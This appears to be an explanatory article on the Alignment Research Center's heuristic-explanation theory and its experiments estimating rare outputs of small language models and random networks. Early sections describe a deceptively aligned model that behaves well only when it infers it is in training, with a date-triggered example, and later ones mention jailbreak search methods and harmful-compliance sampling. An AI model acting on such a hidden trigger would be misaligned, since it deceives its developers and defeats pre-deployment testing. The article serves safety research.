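# Small experiments in the Alignment Research Center's theory of heuristic explanations

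## What is ARC's theory, and why test it on real models?

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) is a nonprofit research organisation in Berkeley, California. It works on AI alignment, the problem of building AI systems that try to do what their operators want. Most groups in the field train, test and probe existing models, whereas ARC mainly does mathematics. Its researchers want to explain a neural network's behaviour precisely enough that an algorithm could work out from the explanation how often the network will fail, even when the failure is too rare to turn up in any test. In October 2024 ARC published what it called its first empirical paper, which compared ways of estimating very rare outputs of small language models. (ARC also used to have a team that evaluated AI models. That team is now a separate organisation, METR.)

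Paul Christiano led ARC's theory team in its early years. He took a PhD in learning theory, the mathematics of what algorithms can learn from data, and then ran the language model alignment team at OpenAI (Filan, 2021). Jacob Hilton also came from OpenAI and has a PhD in set theory, according to *Jacob Hilton*, his profile on the site of MATS, a research training programme. Christiano left ARC in April 2024 and returned to his post as executive director in 2026. Hilton held that post while Christiano was away and became vice president of research when he returned.

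### Failures too rare to sample

Developers train a model to do well on average, but a model that does can still behave terribly on one input in a billion. *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models* (ARC, 2024) explains why such inputs matter. A widely used model handles far more inputs than it was trained on, so a one-in-a-billion event will probably happen eventually, and some events are unacceptable even once. The mix of inputs also changes after release. For example, users who look for "jailbreaks", prompts that get a model past its safety training, make a once-rare kind of input common. The most serious case ARC describes is a deceptively aligned model, which looks for clues about whether it is in training and behaves well only if it is.

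In the talk *Low probability estimation*, Hilton (2025) gave a toy example of such a model. The model infers the current year from each input. Before 2032 it behaves as its developers want, and from 2032 on it does something completely different. To catch this beforehand, testers need an input from which the model infers that the year is 2032. Changing the dates on newspaper articles may not be enough, because a capable model can detect that other details don't fit.

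Low probability estimation requires less of testers because they don't have to find a specific input that would pass as genuine. They write down a broad distribution of inputs, with names and events filled in at random, that probably contains one. Formally, let M be a model, D a distribution of inputs, and C a detector that returns 1 for a catastrophic output and 0 otherwise. The task is to estimate the probability that C(M(x)) = 1 when x is drawn from D.

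Naive sampling runs the model on random inputs and counts how often an event occurs. This works only if the event is common enough to show up. In n runs, an event much rarer than 1/n will nearly always have a count of zero. Wu and Hilton (2024) pointed out in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* that a count of zero doesn't show whether the probability is 10^-10 or 10^-20.

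The usual remedy for rare failures is adversarial training, which searches for inputs that cause bad outputs and adds them to the training data. Wu and Hilton noted that training against one search method generally protects poorly against others. In some cases, no feasible search succeeds. ARC's example is a model that outputs the SHA-256 hash of its input, a standard cryptographic function. Finding an input that produces a given hash is computationally infeasible, but estimating how often that hash comes up is easy. Treating the 256 output bits as random gives a probability of 2^-256, or about 10^-77.

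### Heuristic explanations

ARC's theory generalises that last step, in which we treat something as random because nobody has shown a pattern in it. A heuristic explanation is a formal account of why a computation behaves as it does. An algorithm uses the explanation to estimate that behaviour, and assumes that two quantities are unrelated unless the explanation identifies a link between them. ARC calls this default assumption the presumption of independence.

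ARC worked through a simple case in *Competing with sampling* (2025). Suppose a catastrophe needs three independent events, each with a probability of one in a million, so that its own probability is 10^-18. Naive sampling would need about 10^18 runs to see one catastrophe, while measuring each event separately takes about a million runs per event, or three million in total. The resulting estimate would be rough, since a one-in-a-million event fails to appear in a million runs about 37% of the time. But even with a hundred times as many runs, measuring the events separately would still take billions of times fewer runs than naive sampling.

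The estimate takes less work only because it relies on knowledge of how the computation fits together, so it is only as good as that knowledge. Suppose someone discovers that the three events share a cause, so that whenever one happens the other two do as well. The true probability is then one in a million, a trillion times the original estimate. ARC calls estimates like the original one "defeasible", meaning that they stand until somebody points out further structure. In ARC's example, the tester already knows that the events are independent. The presumption of independence is for the more usual situation, where nobody has found a link or ruled one out.

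Hilton sketched how this might work inside a network. An algorithm finds three neurons, one that responds to the president's name and two that respond to other clues, and determines that the bad behaviour follows if all three fire at once. It can then estimate the probability of the behaviour without having any input that makes all three fire.

A proof would remove the doubt, but ARC argued in *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* (2024) that proof is too strict a standard for large networks. A proof must account for every way a network's parts could interact, including ways that are incidental to the behaviour in question. Proving that structure is absent is also hard in general. For example, zeros should make up a tenth of the decimal digits of π, since nothing suggests otherwise, but when ARC wrote, mathematicians regarded a proof of this as out of reach.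 A heuristic explanation can give the answer as 1/10 without a proof.

Heuristic explanations also differ from those in mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to reverse-engineer networks into terms people can understand. A researcher in that field might say that one neuron detects curves and passes the result to another, assuming without checking the whole network that no third neuron cancels the signal. ARC regards this as informal heuristic explanation. It wants to express the same reasoning in a formal language that an algorithm can take as input, and it accepts that the result could be as large as the network and just as incomprehensible to people. In *ARC is hiring theoretical researchers* (2023), ARC described its formal arguments as machine-verifiable, like a formal proof, and open to revision, like an interpretability finding.

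If people cannot judge an explanation by reading it, they need another way to tell whether it is good. ARC proposed "surprise accounting", which scores an explanation in bits, where lower scores are better. The score is the surprise in the explanation itself (roughly, how many arbitrary choices it contains) plus the surprise that remains in the behaviour given the explanation.

ARC's worked example is a circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates with eight inputs, which looks random but outputs TRUE on all 256 possible inputs. Without an explanation, each output could be TRUE or FALSE, so the outputs carry 256 bits of surprise. A partial explanation is that the last gate is an OR, which outputs TRUE three-quarters of the time on random inputs. Stating this takes one bit and lowers the total, explanation plus remaining surprise, to about 107 bits. The full explanation is that the bottom half of the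 circuit is the exact negation of the top half, so the last gate takes the OR of a statement and its opposite. Writing this out gate by gate takes 23 bits and leaves no surprise. The best explanation here is a proof, but if the circuit computed a cryptographic hash instead, ARC would not expect any explanation to do better than treating its output as random.

In *Returning to ARC* (2026), Christiano separates two assumptions behind applying the theory to large models. The first, which he thinks very likely, is that all computational phenomena have good explanations. The second is that explaining a behaviour is not much harder than finding it, so that a process like the one that trains a network could also produce its explanation. He gives this less than even odds, and gives ARC about a 10% chance of reaching its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers' labour obsolete.

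### The October 2024 map

In October 2024, ARC published *A bird's eye view of ARC's research*, a diagram with commentary showing how its projects fit together. Their overall goal is to develop alignment methods that keep working as AI systems become more capable. Most of ARC's research aimed either to keep a model aligned on inputs unlike those it trained on, or to get a model to report what it has worked out instead of what a human would believe. ARC hoped to make progress on both problems with heuristic explanations.

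Low probability estimation is the application aimed mainly at unfamiliar inputs. Developers would choose or train a model whose best available explanation gives no reason to expect a catastrophe, even a hypothetical one that nobody could trigger on purpose.

The other main application is mechanistic anomaly detection, which means checking whether a model's output on a new input arises in the same way as its outputs in training. For example, a model that monitors security cameras might report that nothing is wrong because the building is undisturbed, or because an intruder has tampered with a camera. The report is the same in both cases, but the mechanism that produces it differs. This idea has proved hard to define precisely. ARC had mostly set it aside by 2026, according to *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026), in which an ARC researcher admitted to having no clear account of how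 it would work. Low probability estimation, by contrast, had a definition that ARC could already test on a real model.

### Compact proofs

Earlier in 2024, before its own paper came out, ARC supported a project on "compact proofs" by Jason Gross, Rajashree Agrawal, Lawrence Chan and others. By ARC's account, they trained a small transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, to pick the largest of several numbers. They then wrote several formal proofs that the network's accuracy was at least a certain level.

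The longest proof checks every possible input and gives the tightest bound. The shortest shows only that the network is at least 0% accurate, which is true of any network. Between these extremes, proofs that used some of the network's internal structure gave tighter bounds than other proofs of the same length. ARC was pleased to see a clear case where better understanding went with shorter proofs. It also saw that the bounds loosened as the proofs got shorter, because each proof had to assume the worst case for every interaction it did not examine in detail. ARC concluded that provable guarantees would not carry over to large networks.

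Gabriel Wu, who was visiting ARC, then drafted a heuristic explanation of the same network. It roughly followed one of the proofs but approximated the error terms instead of bounding them, and its estimates were much closer to the network's true accuracy than the proved lower bounds were. This was encouraging, although the estimates, unlike the bounds, came with no guarantee. The network was also small enough to test on every input, and it was usually correct, so the draft left open whether such estimates could give the probability of an event too rare for ordinary testing to catch.

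### ARC's reasons for experiments

Wu and Hilton studied that question in the October 2024 paper, where the method closest to ARC's theory beat naive sampling but lost to methods that search for inputs. ARC called low probability estimation a concrete problem that may require methods to use a model's internal activations when it announced the paper. For a small model, researchers can find the true probability by brute force and score every method against it. This also let ARC compare its approach with methods not based on its theory. ARC described its method as an early proof of concept for estimates based on the presumption of independence.

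Wu and Hilton had a further reason to pursue such methods even when other methods outperform them. Training a model to lower an estimate that came from searching for bad inputs is essentially adversarial training. An estimate that needs no such search would give developers a new way to train a rare behaviour out of a model. Hilton later also recommended the problem to interpretability researchers as a way to test whether their understanding of a network is useful for safety.

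These reasons apply to a particular line of work, and ARC never announced a general policy of adding experiments to its theory. Its public statements on method mostly favour theoretical work. In *My research methodology* (2021), Christiano described alternating between devising an alignment algorithm and thinking of a plausible story about how it fails. This is worst-case reasoning, since one such story is enough to reject an algorithm, even if it would work well on typical models. ARC says that this approach lets it rule out most algorithms without implementing them, but that it may miss strategies that exploit the structure of realistic models. Its 2023 hiring post offered candidates problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science and set out no experimental programme. The current hiring page treats a background in empirical machine learning as a plus, not a requirement.

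ARC came closest to stating a policy in its October 2024 map, where it wrote that it ran experiments mostly to generate and probe theoretical ideas, not to test assumptions about how AI systems behave. ARC's website has also said, before and after a change in its research focus, that over the long term ARC will probably combine theoretical and empirical work. Christiano gave the fullest argument for combining them in a 2021 essay. He wanted theory and applied work to proceed in parallel, partly because he saw perhaps a 50% chance that no big theoretical insight was coming, and partly because experiments might turn up something that changes how researchers think about alignment. But he was writing about alignment research in general, three years before the paper on rare outputs.

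ARC may have had other motives that it did not give when it announced the paper. It may have wanted a way to judge its estimates. In 2025 ARC acknowledged that it had previously had no particular benchmark for deciding whether they were good enough, and Hilton said it had been hard to see why formal criteria such as bits of surprise were necessary. An experiment with known answers avoids that difficulty. The change of leadership may also have contributed, since Hilton, who led the project after Christiano left, had worked on scaling laws and interpretability at OpenAI. It cannot be the whole explanation, however, because Christiano himself contributed to the research before April 2024.

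## What did the experiment on rare language-model outputs find?

Wu and Hilton chose about the simplest rare event that a language model can produce. A language model reads text as a series of tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives every token in its vocabulary a score, called a logit, for how well it would fit next. In the experiment the model always output the top-scoring token, so there was no randomness in its answer to a given input. The task was to estimate, for a target token t and a distribution D of inputs,

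Pr[M(x) = t], where x is a random input from D.

The target token stands in for a catastrophe. In his talk, Hilton used the example of "tree".

### The design

The experiment used three small transformers, with one, two and four layers. Wu and Hilton wrote eight input distributions. Each sets how often every token appears at each position, independently of the other positions. For example, one produces random hexadecimal strings, and others produce jumbled English words or scraps of Python code that end in a colon.

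To find the true probabilities, they ran each model on 2^32 (about 4.3 billion) random inputs from each distribution and counted its outputs. They then picked 256 targets at random from the tokens with probabilities between 10^-9 and 10^-5. (The hexadecimal distribution had only 159 such tokens on the two-layer model and 135 on the four-layer model, so they used them all.)

Each estimation method had a budget of roughly 2^16, or 65,536, runs of the model. For a target with a probability of 10^-7, naive sampling on that budget would get an average of 65,536 × 10^-7, or about 0.007, hits, so its estimate would be zero more than 99 times out of 100. To guard against overfitting, Wu and Hilton developed their methods on four of the distributions and held back the other four until the methods were final. The results were qualitatively the same on both sets of four.

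### Two methods that search for inputs

Importance sampling draws inputs from a new distribution q that makes the target likelier than the original distribution p does. It then corrects for the change. If q produces some input a thousand times as often as p, a hit on that input counts for only a thousandth. The estimate is the average of

p(x)/q(x) if M(x) = t, and 0 otherwise.

This estimate is right on average if q gives a nonzero probability to every input that yields the target. However, samples from a poor q may include no such inputs, or only a few with very large weights. The two importance sampling methods differ in how they build q.

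Independent Token Gradient Importance Sampling, or token reweighting for short, keeps the positions independent and changes how often each token appears. The gradient of the target's logit gives a rough measure of how much the logit would rise if a given token stood at a given position. Averaged over many inputs, this gives token x_i at position i a score s_i(x_i), and the new distribution is

q_i(x_i) ∝ p_i(x_i) · exp(s_i(x_i)/T).

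The temperature T controls how far q moves from p. The scores and q depend on each other, so the algorithm alternates between updating them. It starts with all scores at zero, then draws a batch of 256 inputs and updates the scores, repeating this step 256 times. The final estimate is the average over all the batches.

Token reweighting cannot represent a model that responds to combinations, such as one that outputs the target only if the last two tokens match. Metropolis–Hastings Importance Sampling, the random-walk method, can. It scores the whole input by the target's logit, M_t(x):

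q(x) ∝ p(x) · exp(M_t(x)/T).

The algorithm cannot sample from this distribution directly, so it walks through the space of inputs. At each step it picks a position at random, uses the gradient to propose a replacement token, and accepts or rejects the change by a rule that makes the walk visit each input roughly in proportion to its probability under q. It discards the early part of the walk, which still depends on the starting point. Wu and Hilton adapted the proposal step from Greedy Coordinate Gradient, an algorithm for finding jailbreaks.

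### Two methods that extrapolate

Activation extrapolation records the model's internal values or logits on ordinary inputs, fits a distribution to them, and calculates how often that distribution would produce the target. It therefore doesn't need an input that produces the target.

Quadratic Logit Decomposition (QLD) is the method closest to ARC's theory. It works as follows:

1. Run the model on n = 65,536 random inputs and record the 512 numbers in its final hidden layer, just before the linear step that turns them into logits.
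2. Change coordinates so that the 512 values are uncorrelated and equally spread out.
3. Find the shortest vector in these coordinates that makes the model output the target, and call its direction d. If the values followed a Gaussian (bell-curve) distribution, this vector would be the likeliest way for the target to come up.
4. Split each recorded vector into a part a along d and a remainder b.
5. Combine every a with every b, including those from different inputs, and report the fraction of combinations that yield the target:

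(number of pairs i, j for which a_i + b_j yields t) / n².

The last step turns 65,536 samples into 65,536², or about 4.3 billion, synthetic ones. Suppose the target requires an unusual a and an unusual b, each of which occurs once in 10,000 inputs. If they are independent, the true probability is 10^-8. The original sample will contain six or seven inputs with each property but almost certainly none with both. About 43 of the 4.3 billion synthetic pairs will have both, which gives an estimate of 10^-8. For each b, the values of a that yield the target form a single interval, so the algorithm can sort the a values once and quickly count those inside the interval instead of checking every pair.

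The pairing is valid only if a and b are independent, but step 2 ensures only that they are uncorrelated. For example, a number drawn with equal probability from −1, 0 and 1 is uncorrelated with its square but completely determines it. QLD relies on independence and cannot detect when a and b are dependent. It also offers no advantage if the target depends on a alone, because the pairs then contain no information that the original samples lacked.

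Hilton has said the method looks a little ad hoc. The researchers first modelled the logits as Gaussian and found the fit was poor in the tails, where rare events lie. Most of the benefit had come from splitting the logits in two, so they kept the split but stopped assuming a Gaussian distribution.

Gaussian Logit Difference is a simpler baseline. For each input, it records the target's logit minus the highest logit. It treats these differences as Gaussian with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and estimates the chance that the target has the highest logit as Pr[N(μ, σ²) ≥ 0]. In practice, Wu and Hilton used a similar formula with constants fitted to the known probabilities.

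### Scoring the estimates

An ordinary squared error would hardly register the difference between 10^-6 and 10^-9. Wu and Hilton instead used the Itakura–Saito loss, which depends only on the ratio r of the true probability to the estimate:

loss = r − ln r − 1.

A perfect estimate has r = 1 and a loss of 0. If the estimate is ten times too high, r is 0.1 and the loss is about 1.4. If it is ten times too low, r is 10 and the loss is about 6.7. The loss is therefore much larger for underestimates than for overestimates, which makes sense if the event is a catastrophe.

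Several methods often returned an estimate of zero, which would make the loss infinite. Wu and Hilton therefore passed each method's estimates x through a fitted curve, ax^c + b, before scoring them, so an estimate of zero became the constant b. They chose a, b and c to minimise the loss, and tested each target on a curve fitted to the others. Naive sampling would return zero for nearly every target, so they represented it by the best constant guess.

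### The ranking

Both importance sampling methods beat QLD on average at every model size. QLD beat the Gaussian method, which was barely better than always guessing the same value. The table gives the average losses over the eight distributions, and lower losses are better.

| Method | 1 layer | 2 layers | 4 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best constant (naive sampling) | 2.49 | 2.59 | 2.62 |
| Gaussian Logit Difference | 2.36 | 2.50 | 2.48 |
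| Quadratic Logit Decomposition | 1.70 | 2.09 | 2.16 |
| Token reweighting | 1.37 | 1.70 | 1.92 |
| Metropolis–Hastings random walk | 1.55 | 1.65 | 1.48 |

Token reweighting did best on the one-layer model, but the random walk did slightly better than it on the two-layer model and clearly better on the four-layer model. Wu and Hilton think this is because larger models respond more to combinations of tokens, which a linear approximation misses. QLD's lead over a constant guess also shrank with depth, from 0.80 to 0.46. Three small models are too few to establish a trend, but a lead that shrinks with depth would be a problem for a method meant for large networks.

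The scores behind these averages vary widely. On the four-layer model, the random walk scored 0.55 on prompts that list words by their first letter ("A for American") and 2.19 on Spanish tokens, where QLD scored 1.77. Across the 24 combinations of model and distribution, QLD beat at least one of the importance sampling methods in ten, but it beat both only once, on Spanish tokens with the one-layer model. It beat a constant in all 24, sometimes by very little.

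Even the best method was imprecise. Wu and Hilton also scored the estimates by squared error on a logarithmic scale, which gave the same overall ranking. By those scores, on the four-layer model, a constant guess was typically off by a factor of about 14, QLD by about 9 and the random walk by about 5.

The comparison was slightly uneven in compute. The importance sampling methods need a new search for every target, using gradients as well as ordinary runs, while QLD reuses the same 65,536 runs for all 256 targets. However, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) acknowledged that its importance sampling methods were simple by the standards of the field. More advanced ones might have widened the gap, but ARC did not build them because it was more interested in activation extrapolation.

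### A rerun that changed the ranking

*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, July 2026) reran the methods on the same models and distributions with two changes, and QLD outperformed both importance sampling methods.

First, they fixed a bug in the public code for QLD, which improved the method's results. The routine that looks for the shortest vector had wrongly rejected some acceptable solutions near the boundary. Wu and Hilton had reported minor bugs in the same part of the routine but did not expect them to have affected the results.

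Second, Parulekar and Liu scored the raw estimates. They object that the fitted curve relies on the true probabilities, which nobody would have in a real application. They replaced the Itakura–Saito loss with a related one that stays finite when the estimate is zero. Without the curve, the importance sampling methods did badly because they often found no input that produced a rare target and so returned zero. With roughly equal penalties for overestimates and underestimates, the average losses on the four-layer model were 47 for QLD, 380 for the random walk and 707 for token reweighting.

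The original ranking uses a fitted curve to remove any consistent bias, so it shows which method's outputs carry the most information about the true probability. The raw scores show which estimates to trust when there is nothing to calibrate them against, which is the situation of a developer worried about a catastrophe. But the raw scores of the importance sampling methods depend heavily on the size of the penalty for an estimate of zero, and no choice is uniquely correct. QLD tended to overestimate, most of all for the rarest targets. Parulekar and Liu trace this to the presumption of independence.

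They also measured the noise in the "true" probabilities. A token with a probability of 10^-9 comes up only about four times in 2^32 runs, which gives a standard error of about 48%. That is small compared with the methods' own errors, but it makes it hard to tell which method is better when their results on the rarest targets are close.

### Is it a negative result for ARC?

David Matolcsi worked at ARC and contributed some of the theory behind the project. In 2025, before the rerun, he called the paper a negative result for ARC's agenda because the method inspired by its ideas did worse than the baseline. He added that these were only first experiments and not conclusive, but that nobody should count them as evidence for the agenda.

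That was a fair reading of the original numbers, but the rerun weakens it by showing that QLD lost partly because of a bug and a scoring rule that compensated for competing methods' estimates of zero. The rerun still doesn't make the paper good evidence for ARC's theory. When Wu and Hilton gave QLD many more samples, it improved and then levelled off, still behind the importance sampling methods. They concluded that QLD was limited by a poor independence assumption, not a shortage of data.

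Wu and Hilton's main reply is that, for a model that hashes its input, importance sampling would return zero even though the true probability is easy to work out. This proves that search cannot work in every case, but not that trained networks contain failures of this kind, or that ARC's methods could find the probability of a failure that is part pattern and part noise.

The experiment could not have tested this reply. Wu and Hilton knew the true probabilities only because they had already found inputs that produced each target by brute force. A large enough search could therefore find every target, whereas ARC expects its approach to matter most for failures that no search can find. Still, the many zeros in the rerun show that a search with a limited budget can fail even when cryptography isn't hiding the target.

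A listener asked Hilton in what sense QLD looks inside the model. He replied that it uses only the final hidden layer, and that the methods ARC hopes for would do much more with the earlier layers. QLD doesn't explain how the network computes anything, which I would criticize more strongly if it were meant as a finished method.

QLD applies ARC's default assumption without an explanation that could correct it. Whether QLD wins or loses is therefore weak evidence about methods that would include such an explanation.

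### Training against an estimate

Wu and Hilton's other reason to pursue activation extrapolation was that developers could train a model to lower the estimate. With importance sampling, this amounts to adversarial training, because only inputs that produced the bad output contribute to the estimate. In QLD, synthetic combinations that may match no known input contribute instead, so lowering the estimate would push the model's internal values away from the whole region that leads to the bad output. Adversarial training is thus one case of a more general method, in which developers choose an estimator and train the model to lower its estimate.

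Wu and Hilton proposed this but did not try it. The estimate would have to change smoothly with the model's weights, and a simple count of hits does not. Training could also lower the QLD estimate without lowering the true probability, by making unusual values of a and b rarer overall but more likely to occur together.

### Limits of the setting and later work

The experiment assumed that the tokens in a prompt are independent, which isn't true of real prompts. Token reweighting depends on this assumption, which also made the random walk much easier to implement, but QLD would work unchanged on other inputs. Single-token outputs are also unrealistic, as Wu and Hilton acknowledged, because a developer worried about one token could filter it out. The failures that matter probably involve long outputs or a series of actions.

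Most later work has moved to long outputs and changed the source of randomness. In Wu and Hilton's experiment, the input was random. The newer papers mostly fix one prompt and estimate how often randomly sampling the model's response produces a bad one.

In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, presented at the machine learning conference ICML, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) put 313 harmful requests to chat models. Llama-3.1-8B complied harmfully with 1.6% of the requests when it gave its most likely response, but with 74% at least once when 10,000 random responses were sampled for each request. To estimate such probabilities with fewer samples, the researchers made an unsafe version of each model by adding a vector to its internal activations, sampled from that version, and reweighted the results. This matched brute-force estimates with 10 to 20 times fewer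 samples. They also found that innocent rewording of a request could change the probability of harm by several orders of magnitude. Their brute-force check used 10,000 samples per request, so it could not confirm estimates far below 10^-4.

Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, estimated the probabilities of much rarer events by training a copy of the model to produce them and then reweighting the copy's outputs. For one family of events with known probabilities between 10^-9 and 10^-7, their method was on average over 800 times as efficient as naive sampling, even counting the training of the copy. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, used no second model. Their algorithm pauses partway through a batch of responses, groups them by the model's internal representations,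 and continues more of those that seem to be heading towards the rare event, adjusting their weights to keep the estimate unbiased.

These methods use a model's internals or its weights to guide sampling, but they return an estimate of zero unless they find an example of the event. Parulekar and Liu's own method is closer to what ARC wanted, because it doesn't need an input that produces the target. It fits a distribution to the model's final-layer activations and moves towards the target in stages, at each stage keeping the activations that come closest to producing it. With roughly equal penalties for overestimates and underestimates, it beat QLD on the one-layer and four-layer models and about tied with it on the two-layer model, but it took 300 to 400 times as long per target. Parulekar and Liu have tested it only on Wu and Hilton's small models, and some of the activations it reaches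 may not correspond to any real input.

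## What did ARC test next, and did its methods begin to win?

After the language-model experiments, ARC moved to simpler networks and worked mostly on theory. By 2026 its methods beat naive sampling on wide random networks with a few layers. On deeper random networks, variations of sampling did better in a public contest, and ARC could not match sampling on a trained network with only 432 parameters.

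The most direct follow-up to the 2024 paper was an undergraduate thesis, *Deduction-Projection Estimators for Understanding Neural Networks* (Wu, 2025). It added an experiment on a small recurrent network, which takes in a sequence one item at a time. Wu wanted to train the network directly for accuracy. This is normally impossible because a tiny change to a weight almost never changes which answer scores highest, so the gradient of the accuracy is zero almost everywhere. Developers usually train on cross-entropy loss instead, a smooth substitute that rewards putting more probability on the right answer. Wu derived an estimate of the accuracy from the network's structure and trained the network to raise that estimate, which often worked better than training on cross-entropy.

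The thesis therefore tried training a model against an estimate, which Wu and Hilton had only proposed. The experiment was very small, and it estimated the model's ordinary accuracy rather than the probability of a rare failure.

### The matching sampling principle

In 2025 ARC adopted the more specific goal of estimating a network's average output at least as accurately as random sampling does with the same amount of computation. This goal also covers rare failures, since the probability of a catastrophe is the average output of a catastrophe detector. ARC conjectures that the goal can always be met, and calls this conjecture the matching sampling principle.

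As ARC first states it, every architecture M has an estimator G, and every setting θ of the network's weights has a short explanation π, such that for any tolerance ε:

1. G runs in time O(Time(M_θ)/ε²), which is about as long as 1/ε² runs of the network take.
2. G's squared error is at most ε² times the variance of the network's output, which is the expected squared error from averaging 1/ε² random runs.
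3. G is mechanistic, meaning that it deduces the estimate from the network's structure and does not generalise from sampled runs.

This version has a loophole, because π could simply contain the answer. ARC closes it by giving the network a second input c, called the context, and asking for the average output in a randomly chosen context. The explanation can be no longer than a constant times the size of θ, so in general it has no room for a list of answers for every context. The error condition becomes

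E_c[(G(θ, π, c, ε) − E_x[M_θ(c, x)])²] ≤ ε² · E_c[Var_x M_θ(c, x)].

ARC illustrates the third condition with a network that has 2^n possible inputs. The explanation suggests an average output of 0, but the network outputs 1 on all hundred inputs that the estimator checks. A sampling method would estimate the average as 1. A mechanistic estimator would return 100/2^n, because nothing in its explanation connects those hundred inputs to the rest. ARC believes that if the network outputs 1 on every input, a short explanation of this exists. The estimator would need that explanation to return 1.

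ARC argues that such a strict method should keep up with sampling because a gap between the expected and true figures that is too large to be chance must have a structural cause. Suppose a circuit with 100 input bits seems likely to output 1 half the time, but the true figure is 49%. Sampling can detect this gap with about 10,000 runs. The cause might be that the circuit ignores 90 of its input bits and happens to output 1 on 49% of the 1,024 settings of the other ten. An explanation need only identify those ten bits, and the estimator can then check all 1,024 settings and get the exact answer.

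In general, ARC aims only to match sampling, because some behaviour is effectively random and has little structure to exploit. It expects a method that never does worse than sampling to do much better on trained networks, which have a lot of structure. But an explanation is only useful if it can be found. In ARC's "train and explain" version of the principle, a second algorithm builds the explanation while the network trains, and takes at most a constant multiple of the training time. Christiano gives a similar assumption less than a 50% chance of being true.

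The principle gave ARC the benchmark it had lacked. Researchers can give an estimator and random sampling the same amount of computation and compare their errors. But they still have to judge whether the estimator is mechanistic, because ARC has no formal definition of the word.

ARC spent about six months trying to get around this. *On cumulative squared error for mechanistic estimators* (Hilton, Brownlie and colleagues, 2026) describes their conjecture that some mechanistic estimator always does slightly better than sampling. The squared error of sampling falls as 1/n with n samples, and the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … is infinite. They hoped for estimators whose squared errors had a finite sum, which corresponds to a logarithmic speedup. Researchers could then have searched for estimators with that purely formal property, a task well suited to AI systems.

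They found estimators with the speedup for several problems, including the fraction of solutions to a random logic formula. Then, in a collaboration between ARC and OpenAI, an internal OpenAI model found a counterexample to a closely related conjecture. ARC checked the counterexample in the proof assistant Lean and now considers its main conjecture very likely false. The counterexample does not refute the matching sampling principle, and Hilton and colleagues consider it only weak evidence against the principle. However, they call the project, which took about a person-year, a strategic mistake, mainly because they could have predicted that AI systems would probably solve such a formal problem soon.

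### Wide random networks

ARC's clearest success against its benchmark came in May 2026. It concerned multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), simple networks that alternate matrix multiplications with a fixed nonlinear function. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* considers networks of the form

M(x) = W_(L+1) φ(W_L … φ(W_2 φ(W_1 x)) …), with φ(z) = max(z, 0).

Each W is an n-by-n matrix of random weights, and φ is the ReLU function, which replaces negative numbers with zero. The task is to estimate the network's average output over inputs drawn from a standard Gaussian distribution. ARC does this without running the network on any inputs.

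Its method, cumulant propagation, tracks statistics called cumulants from layer to layer. The first cumulant of a variable is its mean, and the second is its variance. For a pair of variables, the second cumulant is their covariance. Higher cumulants measure how a distribution departs from a Gaussian, starting with lopsidedness, and are all zero for a Gaussian.

Before ReLU, the value of a neuron in the first hidden layer is a weighted sum of independent Gaussian inputs, so it is Gaussian too. Its mean is 0, and its variance is the sum of the squared weights, which is about 2 for the random weights ARC used. Standard formulas then give the neuron's mean after ReLU as 1/√π, or about 0.56, and its variance as 1 − 1/π, or about 0.68.

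The second layer is harder because its inputs are no longer Gaussian. But in a wide random network, each neuron adds up many weakly related values, so the sum is close to Gaussian. Higher cumulants capture most of the remaining difference. The algorithm uses the cumulants of each layer to approximate those of the next, and the mean at the last layer is its estimate. Tracking higher cumulants makes the estimate more accurate but takes a lot of computation. In a layer of 256 neurons, a full table of third-order cumulants has 256³ entries, or about 17 million.

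One run of the network takes on the order of n² operations at a fixed depth, so sampling to a tolerance of ε takes on the order of n²/ε². ARC's best algorithm takes n/ε² operations, which is n times fewer for large n. The result holds on average over random weights, and only when the tolerance is so small that sampling would need on the order of n² runs or more.

A result about large widths does not guarantee an advantage at any particular width, so ARC also tested networks with four hidden layers of 256 neurons. Its best algorithms beat sampling across computing budgets spanning seven orders of magnitude. In some cases they matched sampling's error with less than a hundredth of the arithmetic.

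The advantage was even larger for rare events. With about as much arithmetic as N sampled runs, the algorithm sometimes estimated probabilities as low as 1/(100N) to within 30%. If N is a million, that is a one-in-100-million event. But ARC compared its algorithm with naive sampling, not with importance sampling, which had been harder to beat in 2024.

ARC also used its estimates to train one network to imitate another of a different width. Ordinary training did at least as well, so the experiment showed only that training with the estimates is possible.

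The method's most serious limitation is that it relies on the weights being random. It also gets worse as networks get deeper, and although it uses less arithmetic than sampling, it often takes longer to run, partly because ARC made little effort to optimise it for real hardware.

ARC had introduced cumulant propagation in 2022, but says it found the details that made the method accurate enough only after it set out to beat sampling. This suggests that the new benchmark was useful.

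ARC compares its plan to a proof by induction. Every network starts with random weights, so explaining random networks is the base case. The inductive step would be to update the explanation each time training changes the weights. This is much harder, because training can make particular high-order cumulants important, and ARC would have to identify which ones to track. ARC had already run into this problem in 2025 with a two-layer network whose second layer was trained. Dropping the high-order cumulants was no longer safe, and ARC had only a partial solution.

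### Trained networks with 10, 32 and 432 parameters

In January 2026, ARC had shown how hard trained networks are to explain when it released a collection of them with between 8 and 1,408 parameters. ARC's *AlgZoo* describes three in detail. Each is a recurrent network that takes a list of numbers and picks the position of the second largest. ARC aimed to derive each network's accuracy from its weights.

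The smallest has two hidden neurons and 10 parameters, and its lists contain just two numbers, x₀ and x₁. The network compares two scores, and the difference between them is

Δ = a₀x₀ − a₁x₁,

where a₀ and a₁ are positive. Their values depend on which of six wedge-shaped regions of the plane the point (x₀, x₁) falls in. A perfect network would change its answer exactly on the line x₀ = x₁. In four of the regions, the coefficients differ in a direction that guarantees the right answer. In the other two they should be equal but differ by about one part in 2,048, so the network changes its answer slightly off the line. The points it gets wrong lie in two thin slivers, which together make up about 1/(2π × 2,048) of the plane, or 1 in 13,000. This is very close to the measured error rate, and sampling would have needed tens of thousands of runs to be as precise.

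ARC also scored the explanation by surprise accounting. Checking the signs and sizes of the weights takes 14 bits, comparing the coefficients in the four safe regions takes 4, and the two near-equalities take about 22, for a total of about 40 bits. ARC considers a network fully understood when the total surprise is no more than the bits of optimisation that went into selecting the network. It thinks 40 bits plausibly meets this standard, since training probably had to make those coefficients nearly equal.

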